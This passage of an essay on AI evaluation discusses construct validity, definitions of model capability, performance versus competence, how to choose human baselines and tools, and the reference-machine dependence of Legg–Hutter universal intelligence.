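Freiesleben chooses Cronbach and Meehl's network. He argues that Borsboom's theory leaves it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning, beyond behaving as if it did. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have traced narrow features, such as a mechanism for addition or a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also argues that Messick and Kane's theory gives little help in defining reasoning. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs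 typically need a network.

He proposes four steps for building a reasoning benchmark:

1. Define the network. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities, in which reasoning combines tasks such as continuing a number sequence and solving a logical syllogism.
2. Design a benchmark for each task. Its items should represent the task, its scores should agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task, and they should predict results outside the test.
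3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compute it for many models. It should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.
4. If the scores contradict the network, change the benchmarks or the network.

The second half of step 3 checks for benchmarks that measure abilities unrelated to their target, a common fault according to a review of 445 benchmarks that he cites. But the result may be hard to interpret. If newer and larger models are better at almost everything, their reasoning scores will correlate with their emotional intelligence scores even if both benchmarks are good. Comparing models of similar size and age would reduce the problem.

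Step 4 is difficult too. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which contradicts the human network. Freiesleben would first suspect the benchmarks, because their designers are only beginning to validate them properly. The alternative is to accept that reasoning and memory are related differently in models than in people. But changing the network changes what "reasoning" means, so human and model scores might no longer measure the same thing, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

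Borsboom would reply that correlation, however strong, does not prove causation. Freiesleben grants this and claims only that a good fit partly justifies describing models with words from human psychology.

### From fifteen problems to mathematical reasoning

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim someone wants to make. It distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. A system's accuracy on textbook questions is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

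In one of their examples, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It solved 15 of these 20 problems | A correct marking scheme and a record of the test conditions |
| It solves about 75% of IMO problems | Problems that cover the contest's topics and were not in the training data, and enough of them |
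| It does well on textbook linear algebra | Results showing that systems with higher IMO scores also do better on the textbook |
| It reasons mathematically as well as an expert | All of the above kinds, plus evidence that the test measures reasoning, and scores from experts |

Even if a model is tested on a random sample of 20 IMO problems, 15 correct answers are compatible with a long-run success rate on IMO problems anywhere from about 53% to 89%. If users will phrase their problems differently than the IMO does, evaluators must also test other phrasings.

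Salaudeen and colleagues consider the third claim reasonable because IMO problems often involve related techniques. Checking it directly would be better, since linear algebra is mostly a university subject. If the check succeeds, IMO scores are valid for predicting textbook scores, even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is.

The claim about reasoning requires three further checks. The test should cover the parts of mathematical reasoning and reflect how they are related. Its scores should agree with other measures of reasoning, such as experts' assessments, and should not simply reflect something else, such as memory. Salaudeen and colleagues say that these checks depend on the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described, which AI research does not yet have. For now, then, even a high score cannot support the last claim in the table.

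Human scores can also help to validate a benchmark, but only if the conditions of the human test are sound. Salaudeen and colleagues' longer case is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Experts do much better on it than non-experts, which is evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. The designers also let people search the web, to check that the questions need more than looking up facts. But they limited people's time, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this may have made the questions harder for people in a way unrelated to reasoning.

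### Success when a model "tries"

The theories of validity explain when a score is evidence of a capability, but they do not define capability. According to Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because Harding and Sharadin do not assume that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at addition if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at adding.

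One behavioural test of whether a model is attempting a task has two parts. The output should change when the task changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, it will give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". Now suppose the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. Its answer to the original question is still correct, but it also answers 57 when 24 replaces 23, so the original answer was not an attempt at addition.

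The test also detects shortcuts. The language model BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly because it answered yes when the two sentences shared many words. It did worse on examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that shortcuts cannot explain a model's success if the model also succeeds on examples like these.

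Evaluators then discard the outputs that were not attempts to answer and calculate the success rate on the rest. In an invented example, an older model that only continues text gets 1,000 addition questions. It answers 600 of them, 588 correctly, and follows the other 400 with more questions, as if it were writing a worksheet. Its raw score is 58.8%, but it succeeds in 98% of its attempts. If the attempts were all on one-digit numbers, the 98% would be little evidence of whether the model can add longer ones.

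Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. In translation, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct answer, so researchers may have no harmless rewording to try and may have to examine the model's internal workings instead.

### What the definition leaves open

On this definition, a model has a capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the way the software picks each word of the output, and any tools. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the mathematical function at its core and count everything else as conditions, so the food-safety model with and without web search is one model under two sets of conditions. They say this boundary is largely a convention, and that a very elaborate harness may be better described as creating a new model.

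Evaluators also have to choose what counts as success, how often a model must succeed to be reliable, and which changes to a question are relevant. These choices may depend on where people will use the model. A model that has only memorised the answers to a set of mathematics questions cannot do mathematics in general, but it can answer correctly in a job where only those questions come up. As with Rasch's frame of reference, a claim about capability holds only for the stated tasks and conditions.

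It is easier to prove a capability than to rule one out. One suitable prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but however many prompts fail, another might have worked. It is also hard to define capability as what a model would succeed at if it tried, because some models never try. If a developer trained a model until no prompt could make it attempt hate speech, it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, although most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment to this definition, which requires the model to be likely enough to take some action that would lead to success.

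They recommend comparing models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. An evaluator could abuse this freedom by putting the answer in the prompt, but the model would then be copying the answer, which would not count as attempting the task.

The right conditions for testing people depend on what evaluators want to know. To find out what food inspectors can do, evaluators should let them practise the format and work in the way that suits them, even if the model's conditions are different. To find out whether the inspectors or the model do better under one fixed set of conditions, evaluators should test both under those conditions. In practice, a developer may spend weeks improving a prompt but give the human participants only a page of instructions, which makes the comparison unfair to people.

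### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" may know that the past tense is "swam". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to AI, following the example of research on infants. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer than at a supported one, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

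Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with an experiment on programs that recognise images:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a program label it a dog, while people see no difference. One team put a simulated human retina in front of several programs. The changes needed to fool them then made the cat look like a dog to people as well, at least at a glance.
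- Give people machine limits. A program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People's ability to recognise a fragment of a picture collapses below a certain size, while the programs' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the fragments to suit people. With fragments chosen to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

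These programs are now old, but the methods do not depend on them. In each case, a difference that looked fundamental came at least partly from the test.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. They readily suspect that a language model succeeded without competence, but seldom ask whether it failed despite competence. The first of the two biases they describe is "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. They list three other causes of failure:

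- The test may demand an irrelevant skill. Asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better, a model may choose wrongly. But Hu and Frank found that models often do better when researchers simply compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences.
- The model may have too little computation. In one test, a model had to decide whether jars or glow sticks "were too big" for someone who needed larger jars. After a few internal steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps the correct "glow sticks".
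- Another process may interfere. A small network trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method, but memorised answers still lowered its score on new problems until further training removed them.

The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. A model with a general method for addition can add even if no person uses that method, unlike a model that has memorised a huge table of sums and fails on new numbers. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the clearest examples, but reject treating human methods as a requirement.

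A related mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner called "anthropofabulation", is to compare a nonhuman with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics of AI have paid little attention to how they select and score the human side of the comparison. A measured human baseline helps avoid exaggerating human ability because it includes people's mistakes.

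### The nested grammar dispute

A dispute about grammar shows how much the test conditions can matter. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer word "man". Nesting more clauses makes the agreement harder to track. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at difficult sentences of this kind.

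In 2023, Andrew Lampinen re-examined a comparison of how people and language models handle nested sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the test sentences with no preparation. Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to give them a comparable introduction. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

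The result undermines the original comparison, but it has two possible explanations. The examples may have shown the models which task to do, or taught them something about the grammar. The people's training could also have done either. Giving both groups comparable preparation makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what either group knew beforehand.

Millière and Rathkopf treat the case as a warning about mismatched tests. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) doubts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to current language models as it does to people. People find each extra level of nesting harder, and linguists attribute this to limited working memory. The paper sees no reason to think that more time or memory would change how models handle such sentences. That may be true, but Lampinen's result, which did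 not depend on memory, showed that the models' scores varied with the preparation they received. A low score without preparation was therefore weak evidence that they lacked the ability.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the distinction. Its example is a model that cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, but whose probabilities for the possible answers show the relevant competence.

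### Can hidden competence excuse any failure?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that a failure shows a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. This criterion is reasonable, but it helps only if "equally good" is a demanding standard. Anyone can attribute a failure to the prompt, the format or too little computation, and if every such explanation counted, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

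Poor performance sometimes does reflect a lack of ability. Firestone describes Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language, in case only his vocal tract prevented him from speaking. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than chance, although they learned many other visual relations. Firestone checked for unfair limits and found none that could explain the failure. The result applies only to those networks, and later systems need their own tests.

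If an excuse for a low score names a specific obstacle, evaluators can therefore test it by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the score rises. They must also make sure that the remedy does not supply the ability being tested, as a calculator would in a test of mental arithmetic. And they should check the result on new questions, because the best of many prompts, like the best of the ten inspectors, scores well partly by luck. If a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, independently for each prompt, the best of 100 prompts will produce about 15 correct answers.

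A dispute about analogies shows a limit of this method. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or exceeded people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Giving the models such a tool tests whether counting was the obstacle, but not whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Evaluators have to decide that when they define the ability, before they see the scores. Otherwise, the objection is justified.

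## Arguments about whether a human reference can be neutral

The dispute over analogy puzzles left open whether a tool for running code removes an obstacle or supplies part of the ability. The same question arises for people. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper uses a pencil, written digits and a method she learned at school, yet few would say that she cannot multiply. Anyone who produces a human baseline has to decide which of these aids to allow, and the case against neutral baselines starts from that decision:

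1. People's performance on benchmark tasks depends on writing, notation, teaching, instruments and institutions.
2. A designer who removes these aids one by one finds no natural place to stop before language itself.
3. A designer who keeps some of them has to choose which.
4. Every human baseline therefore embodies a choice.

A baseline can involve a choice and still be neutral if nobody disputes that choice, so the argument also requires that the choice of aids be debatable. It usually is, because designers can reasonably disagree about whether to allow test-takers calculators, search engines or AI assistants.

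### What human performance depends on

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) trace human achievement to language, especially written language, and to "communities of knowledge", in which everyone relies on discoveries they know little about. Printing, for example, made it easier to share accurate astronomical tables, which helped sailors navigate. They also point out that intelligence testing developed in school systems that valued written answers to set questions. Most AI benchmarks also ask for written answers to set questions.

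*Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, describes how a team navigated a US Navy ship. Some members took bearings on landmarks, another wrote the bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The ship's position came from the people, instruments and chart working together, which Hutchins called distributed cognition. Testing one sailor without the chart would reveal little about how well the ship navigates.

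Joseph Henrich, another anthropologist, similarly argues that people copy one another so faithfully that knowledge accumulates over generations, and that the adaptive unit is a "collective brain" rather than the individual mind (described in Bakshi, 2026, *What General Intelligence Requires*). A ten-year-old can do long multiplication because other people spent centuries developing the notation.

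In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a statistical study of how models' scores on different benchmarks vary together, Krakauer (2026) adds that writing, mathematics and scientific reasoning appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving substantially. If so, someone with a modern brain but no modern schooling would score close to zero on a mathematics benchmark. It is hard to deny that any written test depends on culture, since taking one requires being able to read.

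### Where the removal of aids could stop

A test of what a food inspector can do "by herself" still depends on what she has learned. The test designer can take away the web, her handbook, her calculator and her paper, but she keeps what she remembers from the handbook, the arithmetic she learned at school, her ability to read, and her language. Without these, she would not understand the questions. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem with "culture-free" tests, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* reports that these attempts basically failed.

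The obvious boundary between a person's own abilities and outside help is the skull. Closed-book exams use this boundary, since candidates can rely only on what is in their heads. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) makes it more precise by defining a cognitive extender as something outside the person whose benefit disappears when it is removed, such as a calculator. A rule of thumb that a person has learned is not an extender, because she has internalised it and it cannot be taken away.

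The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this boundary in 1998. They argued that if a man with a failing memory writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, the notebook is part of his mind. On their view, a process counts as part of the mind because of its function, whether or not it takes place inside the head. Hernández-Orallo and Vold stress that the resource must be a constant, accessible and reliable part of the person's life, and that the view takes it to be partly constitutive of the person's thinking, not merely helpful to it.

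They also acknowledge that the argument fails for a tool that makes something entirely new possible, because it relies on a similarity between what the outside resource does and what a brain could do. It therefore supports allowing a notebook more strongly than allowing a program that searches millions of documents in a second, although tools of that second kind cause the greatest difficulty in comparisons between people and AI.

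The case against neutral baselines does not depend on Clark and Chalmers being right, because a test designer must decide whether to allow a notebook even if it is only an aid. Allowing only what people can remember is a clear rule, but its results are questionable. If one inspector has memorised a table of cooking temperatures and another carries it on a card, they may do equally well at work but score differently on a closed-book test.

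The rule is also hard to apply to a machine. Developers train language models on an enormous written record, which Krakauer calls a "collective archive". Even without web search, a model can use whatever it absorbed from that archive, perhaps including the inspectors' handbook. The person can use what she learned in one lifetime, while the model draws on more text than anyone could read. The model is still not equivalent to a person with a library, because its recall can be wrong or incomplete. But a test without tools does compare two ways of using human culture.

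In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) propose a more principled boundary. They imagine people with Alzheimer's disease trying to find their way. One, in Manhattan without aids, eventually reaches a museum by making random turns, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Another, with a notebook, gets there quickly. A third loses his phone on a walk in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle reason that if the notebook is part of what navigates, so is the street grid.

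To avoid counting the whole world as part of the system, Barack and Jaegle exclude anything that every type of task requires. People need oxygen to navigate, but they also need it to play tennis and to solve equations, so oxygen is only background. On a set of written benchmarks, this rule would make language background too, while a calculator would count as part of the system. But if the designer adds tasks that need no language, such as catching a ball, language is no longer common to all the tasks and counts as part of the system. The boundary therefore depends on which tasks the designer chose. Barack and Jaegle accept that their conditions will leave troublesome cases.

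Designers therefore have at least two clear lines to choose from, the skull and the rule about shared requirements. The claim that there is no natural stopping point is right only in the sense that the facts about human thinking do not determine which line to choose.

### Testing people and models with their tools

Krakauer argues for allowing tools in tests. Many benchmarks were built for models without tools, but newer systems use search engines and run code. He compares testing such a system without tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence "by forbidding them to write anything down". He adds that if the comparison is with human reasoning, people should have their characteristic tools too.

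The analogy is persuasive for claims about what a system or a person can accomplish in practice, but weaker for other purposes. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils have learned their multiplication tables has a good reason to forbid both paper and calculators, and a developer may want to know what a model will do when its web connection fails. The analogy can also hide an imbalance, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them something like scratch paper even in a test "without tools". People who take the same test without paper don't have that aid.

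The phrase "characteristic tools" also doesn't settle which tools to allow. Accountants used desk calculators in 1960 and spreadsheets in 2000. Krakauer notes that people's tools now include language models. If the reference group may use them, the human baseline partly measures AI and will rise whenever someone releases a better model. Forbidding them takes away a tool that many professionals use every day. Either rule can be defended, and anyone reporting the results should state which one the designer used.

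So every human baseline involves choices, but some baselines can still be better than others, and comparisons with people can still be meaningful. Statisticians who measure inflation also have to choose a basket of goods, and no basket suits pensioners and students equally well. They can still tell 2% inflation from 20%, and a basket of only luxury goods would be a bad choice. To show that comparisons with people are meaningless, a critic would also have to show that there are no good reasons to prefer one baseline to another.

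### Conventions in physical measurement

Physical units also began with choices. In the 1790s, French scientists based the metre on one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They could have chosen another fraction or another distance without making any measurement of length false.

Temperature is a closer parallel because its early investigators had no agreed scale for checking their thermometers. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how they proposed fixed points as varied as melting butter and body heat. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing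 the true temperature.

Evaluators can check whether a human baseline is a reproducible convention. If two teams follow the same recruitment and testing instructions and get 67% and 69%, it is reproducible. If they get 45% and 80%, the instructions leave out something important, perhaps pay or prior training. A reproducible baseline may still be a poor choice for a particular use, but readers know what it refers to.

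*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* uses the world's population as its reference, and answers the objection that this is circular by comparing it to measuring in feet. People could take the length of the average human foot as a unit, measure feet with it, and then measure tables and rooms. The unit would come from people, but a room's length in feet would still be a fact about the room. James Watt's horsepower was likewise based on horses and is now used to describe machines that have nothing to do with them.

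The comparison answers the objection that a scale based on people can measure only people. How much further it goes depends on which choice is in dispute:

- **The reference group.** Suppose that two designers test different groups under the same conditions, and that one reports an average of 38% and the other 68%. A system that scores 55% is above one average and below the other, but the order of the systems on the benchmark does not change. This is like using a longer or shorter foot.
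- **The tools.** If a designer adds web search, some systems and some people may gain far more than others, and their order can change. No change of unit can make a table longer than a room that it fits inside.

However, Michell's objection to psychological scales still applies, because choosing a unit by convention does not show that an ability is a quantity.

### References fitted to a purpose

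A designer who knows what a comparison is for has a reason to prefer one baseline. For example, a food manufacturer that may replace its inspectors with AI should test people like them and let them use their usual handbook, because a test without it wouldn't reflect how they work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* mentions automation and information about risks as reasons for comparing AI with people.

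Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish a system that replaces a person from one that extends what the person can do. In their translation example, a person who knows a little of both languages uses a machine translator interactively. She gives it the easy parts, keeps the parts she thinks it would translate badly, and corrects its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the two together to do much better than either alone. The right comparison therefore depends on whether the decision is about replacing a person or extending what the person can do.

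| Decision | People to test | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the inspectors | Inspectors with their usual handbook, time and colleagues | The system as the company would install it |
| Give the inspectors an AI system | Inspectors with their usual aids | Similar inspectors with the AI system added |
| Prepare for a loss of internet access | Inspectors with printed materials only | The system without web search |

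In an invented example, food inspectors using their handbook answer 84% of questions correctly, an AI system answers 80%, and inspectors using both answer 91%. These scores give the inspectors' company a reason not to replace them and a reason to buy the system. Asking whether AI has reached the level of a food inspector is less useful, because the answer would not distinguish between these two decisions.

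A purpose still leaves some choices open. The manufacturer could test its present staff, the people it could hire next year, or only those who have finished training. It must also decide whether a colleague's advice counts as an aid, which matters if its inspectors consult one another about difficult cases. But it can settle these questions by considering whom it would otherwise pay to do the work, and under what conditions.

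Choosing a baseline to suit a particular decision works less well for general claims. A developer that announces "human-level reasoning" to the public has no single decision in mind, and its readers may be making many different ones. A baseline chosen for a hospital may mislead a school. A designer therefore needs another reason for choosing a baseline, and the usual one is fairness.

### Matched conditions

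*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions and tools, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental abilities, evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result would be a profile instead of a single verdict, because a system could outperform 95% of people in one ability and do worse than most of them in another.

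The proposal does not try to remove culture. DeepMind includes the education requirement because it wants to know how systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling. The requirement suits that purpose, but it excludes every adult who left school earlier. The proposal also leaves open which country's adults the sample should represent. A representative sample of adults in Denmark could still be a poor guide to people in general.

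The proposal also has no general rule about tools. DeepMind prefers to test a system together with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it. It acknowledges that, awkwardly, the same model then becomes more intelligent when someone adds a tool, just as a person would with a calculator. It also notes that if a system can search the web during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. DeepMind concludes that designers must consider each test individually, but that people should at least have the same tools as the system.

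The same tools may not be equally useful to a person and a model. Someone who has never programmed gains almost nothing from a Python interpreter, which runs code. A model may write a correct program in seconds but click on the wrong cell of a spreadsheet. Suppose a designer tests adults and a model on questions about long tables of sales figures. The results below are invented.

| Tools given to both | Adults | Model |
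|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Python interpreter | 42% | 95% |
| Spreadsheet operated with a mouse | 85% | 70% |

In every row, the model and the adults work under the same conditions. The model leads by 10 points without tools and by 53 points with Python, while the adults lead by 15 points with the spreadsheet. A designer who selected the tools after seeing these results could choose the winner and still truthfully report that both were treated equally. Equal time limits raise the same problem, since in ten minutes a person may read four web pages and a model hundreds.

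People and language models receive even identical instructions in different forms. People usually read text by eye, while a language model receives it as small chunks that software has converted into numbers. DeepMind describes this as in one sense an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to find letters and words in an image. But the conversion loses information, as models' difficulties with spelling show. The format can therefore help the model with questions about a sentence's meaning but hinder it with questions about the letters.

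Designers could let each side choose its own tools, so that people use the spreadsheet and the model uses Python. In the invented example, the model would then lead by 95% to 85%. That comparison suits a question about the best each side can do, but the conditions would no longer match. Designers could instead train everyone to use the same tools, but this might take weeks of programming lessons and would change the kind of people in the reference group.

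Testing humans and the model under matching conditions is still useful because it rules out some explanations for a gap between their scores. If both have web search, the model's lead can't be due to only the model being able to look things up. But matching conditions can't make the choice of tools neutral, so designers should record before testing which tools they chose and why, and whether the participants knew how to use them.

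### The claim that comparison is incoherent

Barack and Jaegle go further than denying that baselines are neutral, and argue that comparing agents across contexts is "at best challenging and at worst incoherent" because different agents adapt to different contexts. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context", which may include tools, other agents and surroundings, rather than to the agent alone. They compare this to a circuit in which a battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb, though none of them can do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

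The main example compares two toolmakers. Fred, a master craftsman of the Stone Age, spent years learning to make excellent hand axes. George, in the year 3000, pushes a few buttons to control an automated factory, which keeps working even when he is inattentive. George makes far better tools with much less effort. He would also do better on a modern aptitude test, for which his schooling prepared him. But only Fred is outstanding among his own contemporaries.

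The question of who is more intelligent has no clear answer here, but several narrower questions do. George with his factory makes better tools than Fred with his stones. Fred ranks higher than George when each is compared with other toolmakers of his own time. If both had grown up in George's world, Fred might have been more successful, or his patience with a harsh apprenticeship might have been of little use. Each question holds different things constant, and a researcher could in principle investigate each one. The example shows that the unqualified question is incomplete, but not that comparing people in different circumstances is incoherent.

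Barack and Jaegle largely accept this. They allow that, given a measure of performance, one agent can be better at a stated task than another agent in a different context. They also say that an evaluation with a fixed context and a fixed set of tasks avoids incommensurability, because it measures performance only on that set. They object to treating the result as a general quantity of intelligence. Their objection therefore applies to the headline "smarter than humans" but not to a benchmark report that names the tasks, tools and people.

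The argument that context is part of what is intelligent also has a gap. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle raise this objection themselves and call the problem profound. They try to solve it with their rule about excluding what every task requires, but they do not claim that the rule always works. Someone who rejects their view can say that the ability belongs to the person and that the tools are conditions for using it. On either view, benchmark reports need to include the conditions.

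They also conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense of performing well at any task in any context. This does not rule out a system that outperforms every person at every task people now do. They reply that such a system would exist only in a changed world, where people would have new tools and different tasks. That may be true, but an employer could still compare the system with people at the old tasks.

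### Measuring intelligence without people

If every human reference involves a choice, one alternative is to define intelligence without mentioning people. Shane Legg, who is now one of the contributors to DeepMind's proposal, attempted this with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which sought a concept that would apply to all kinds of systems. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

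Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ* in the set *E*

- Υ(*π*), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence score.
- *π* is the agent's policy, the rule that selects its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce.
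- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The formula contains no human score, but it still depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of the reference machine that runs the programs. This choice affects how long each program is. For example, a language with a built-in command for dealing cards can describe a card game in fewer instructions than a language without one.

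Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On machine 1, the shortest program is 2 bits for the maze and 4 bits for the card game, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. Machine 2 reverses the lengths. (Real programs would be far longer.) Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game, and agent B's is 0.3 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
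|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Agent B | 0.131 | 0.244 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9/4 + 0.3/16, or about 0.244, and is the more intelligent agent. B is the more intelligent agent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can matter a lot in the intelligence formula, though it is harmless for many other uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Switching machines provably changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 20, the change hardly matters when compressing a billion-bit file, but in the intelligence formula 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million.

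In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. Another reference machine brings AIXI's score as close as one likes to the minimum. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to maximise expected reward, and it has the highest possible score when it and the test use the same machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

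Their construction can favour even a foolish policy, such as always pressing the left button. They invent an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Then they choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of, say, 0.005. If always pressing left would earn 0.6 in the ordinary mixture, it scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 0.6, or 0.303, on this machine. An agent that starts with a different button gets nothing from the heavily weighted environment and at most 0.005 from the rest.

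No one would choose this machine for a serious test. The proof shows that for almost any ranking, there is a machine that produces it, but it doesn't show that two sensible machines would rank ordinary agents differently. Still, Leike and Hutter point out that researchers have looked for a natural reference machine and found none. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore includes the choice of weights in its notation, so that a score always refers to a particular set of weights. It also mentions a proposal to choose symmetrical weights, which would give a random agent a score of exactly 1/2. This is another reasonable convention, like the choice of a fixed point on a thermometer.

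*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) separately objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Most human jobs would have a complexity far above 100 bits. An agent could therefore improve greatly at diagnosing disease or running a company without noticeably changing its score.

The choice of a reference machine is also harder to justify by a test's purpose than the choice of a human baseline. A manufacturer can explain why it compared a food safety system with its own inspectors, but it would struggle to explain why one universal machine suits food safety better than another. And a formula that doesn't involve people cannot by itself support a claim about human level. To make such a claim, researchers would have to test people in the same environments and decide whether to let them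 take notes.

### Verdicts that do not depend on the choice

Designers can find out how much a choice matters by varying it. In the food-safety example, the human figures ranged from 38% for the average adult to 95% for the ten inspectors as a group, so the choice of figure determined whether the model's 55% was above or below "human level". A model that scored 97% under the same conditions would be above every human figure, so readers would not need to agree on which one is right.

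The same check applies to tools. If inspectors with a handbook average 98%, the model's 97% is better than the average for inspectors working from memory, but no better than the average for inspectors using the handbook, as they do at work. Because no neutral baseline is available, a lead over both adults and inspectors, with and without the handbook, is stronger evidence than a larger lead over one group under one set of rules.

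## Reviews of published human baselines

A model's lead over several human reference groups is only as convincing as the figures for those groups. *Position*, which Kevin Wei and eight colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how researchers produce such figures. The team drew recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products.

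Wei and colleagues concluded that existing methods for measuring human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support the frequent claims of "super-human" performance. They want researchers to improve these baselines rather than collect fewer of them.

Poor rigour and poor documentation are different faults. If a paper reports only "human accuracy: 68%", the figure may come from ten trained inspectors or from two friends of the benchmark's designer. A reviewer can use a checklist to identify the missing information, but someone would have to measure human accuracy again to find out whether 68% is wrong.

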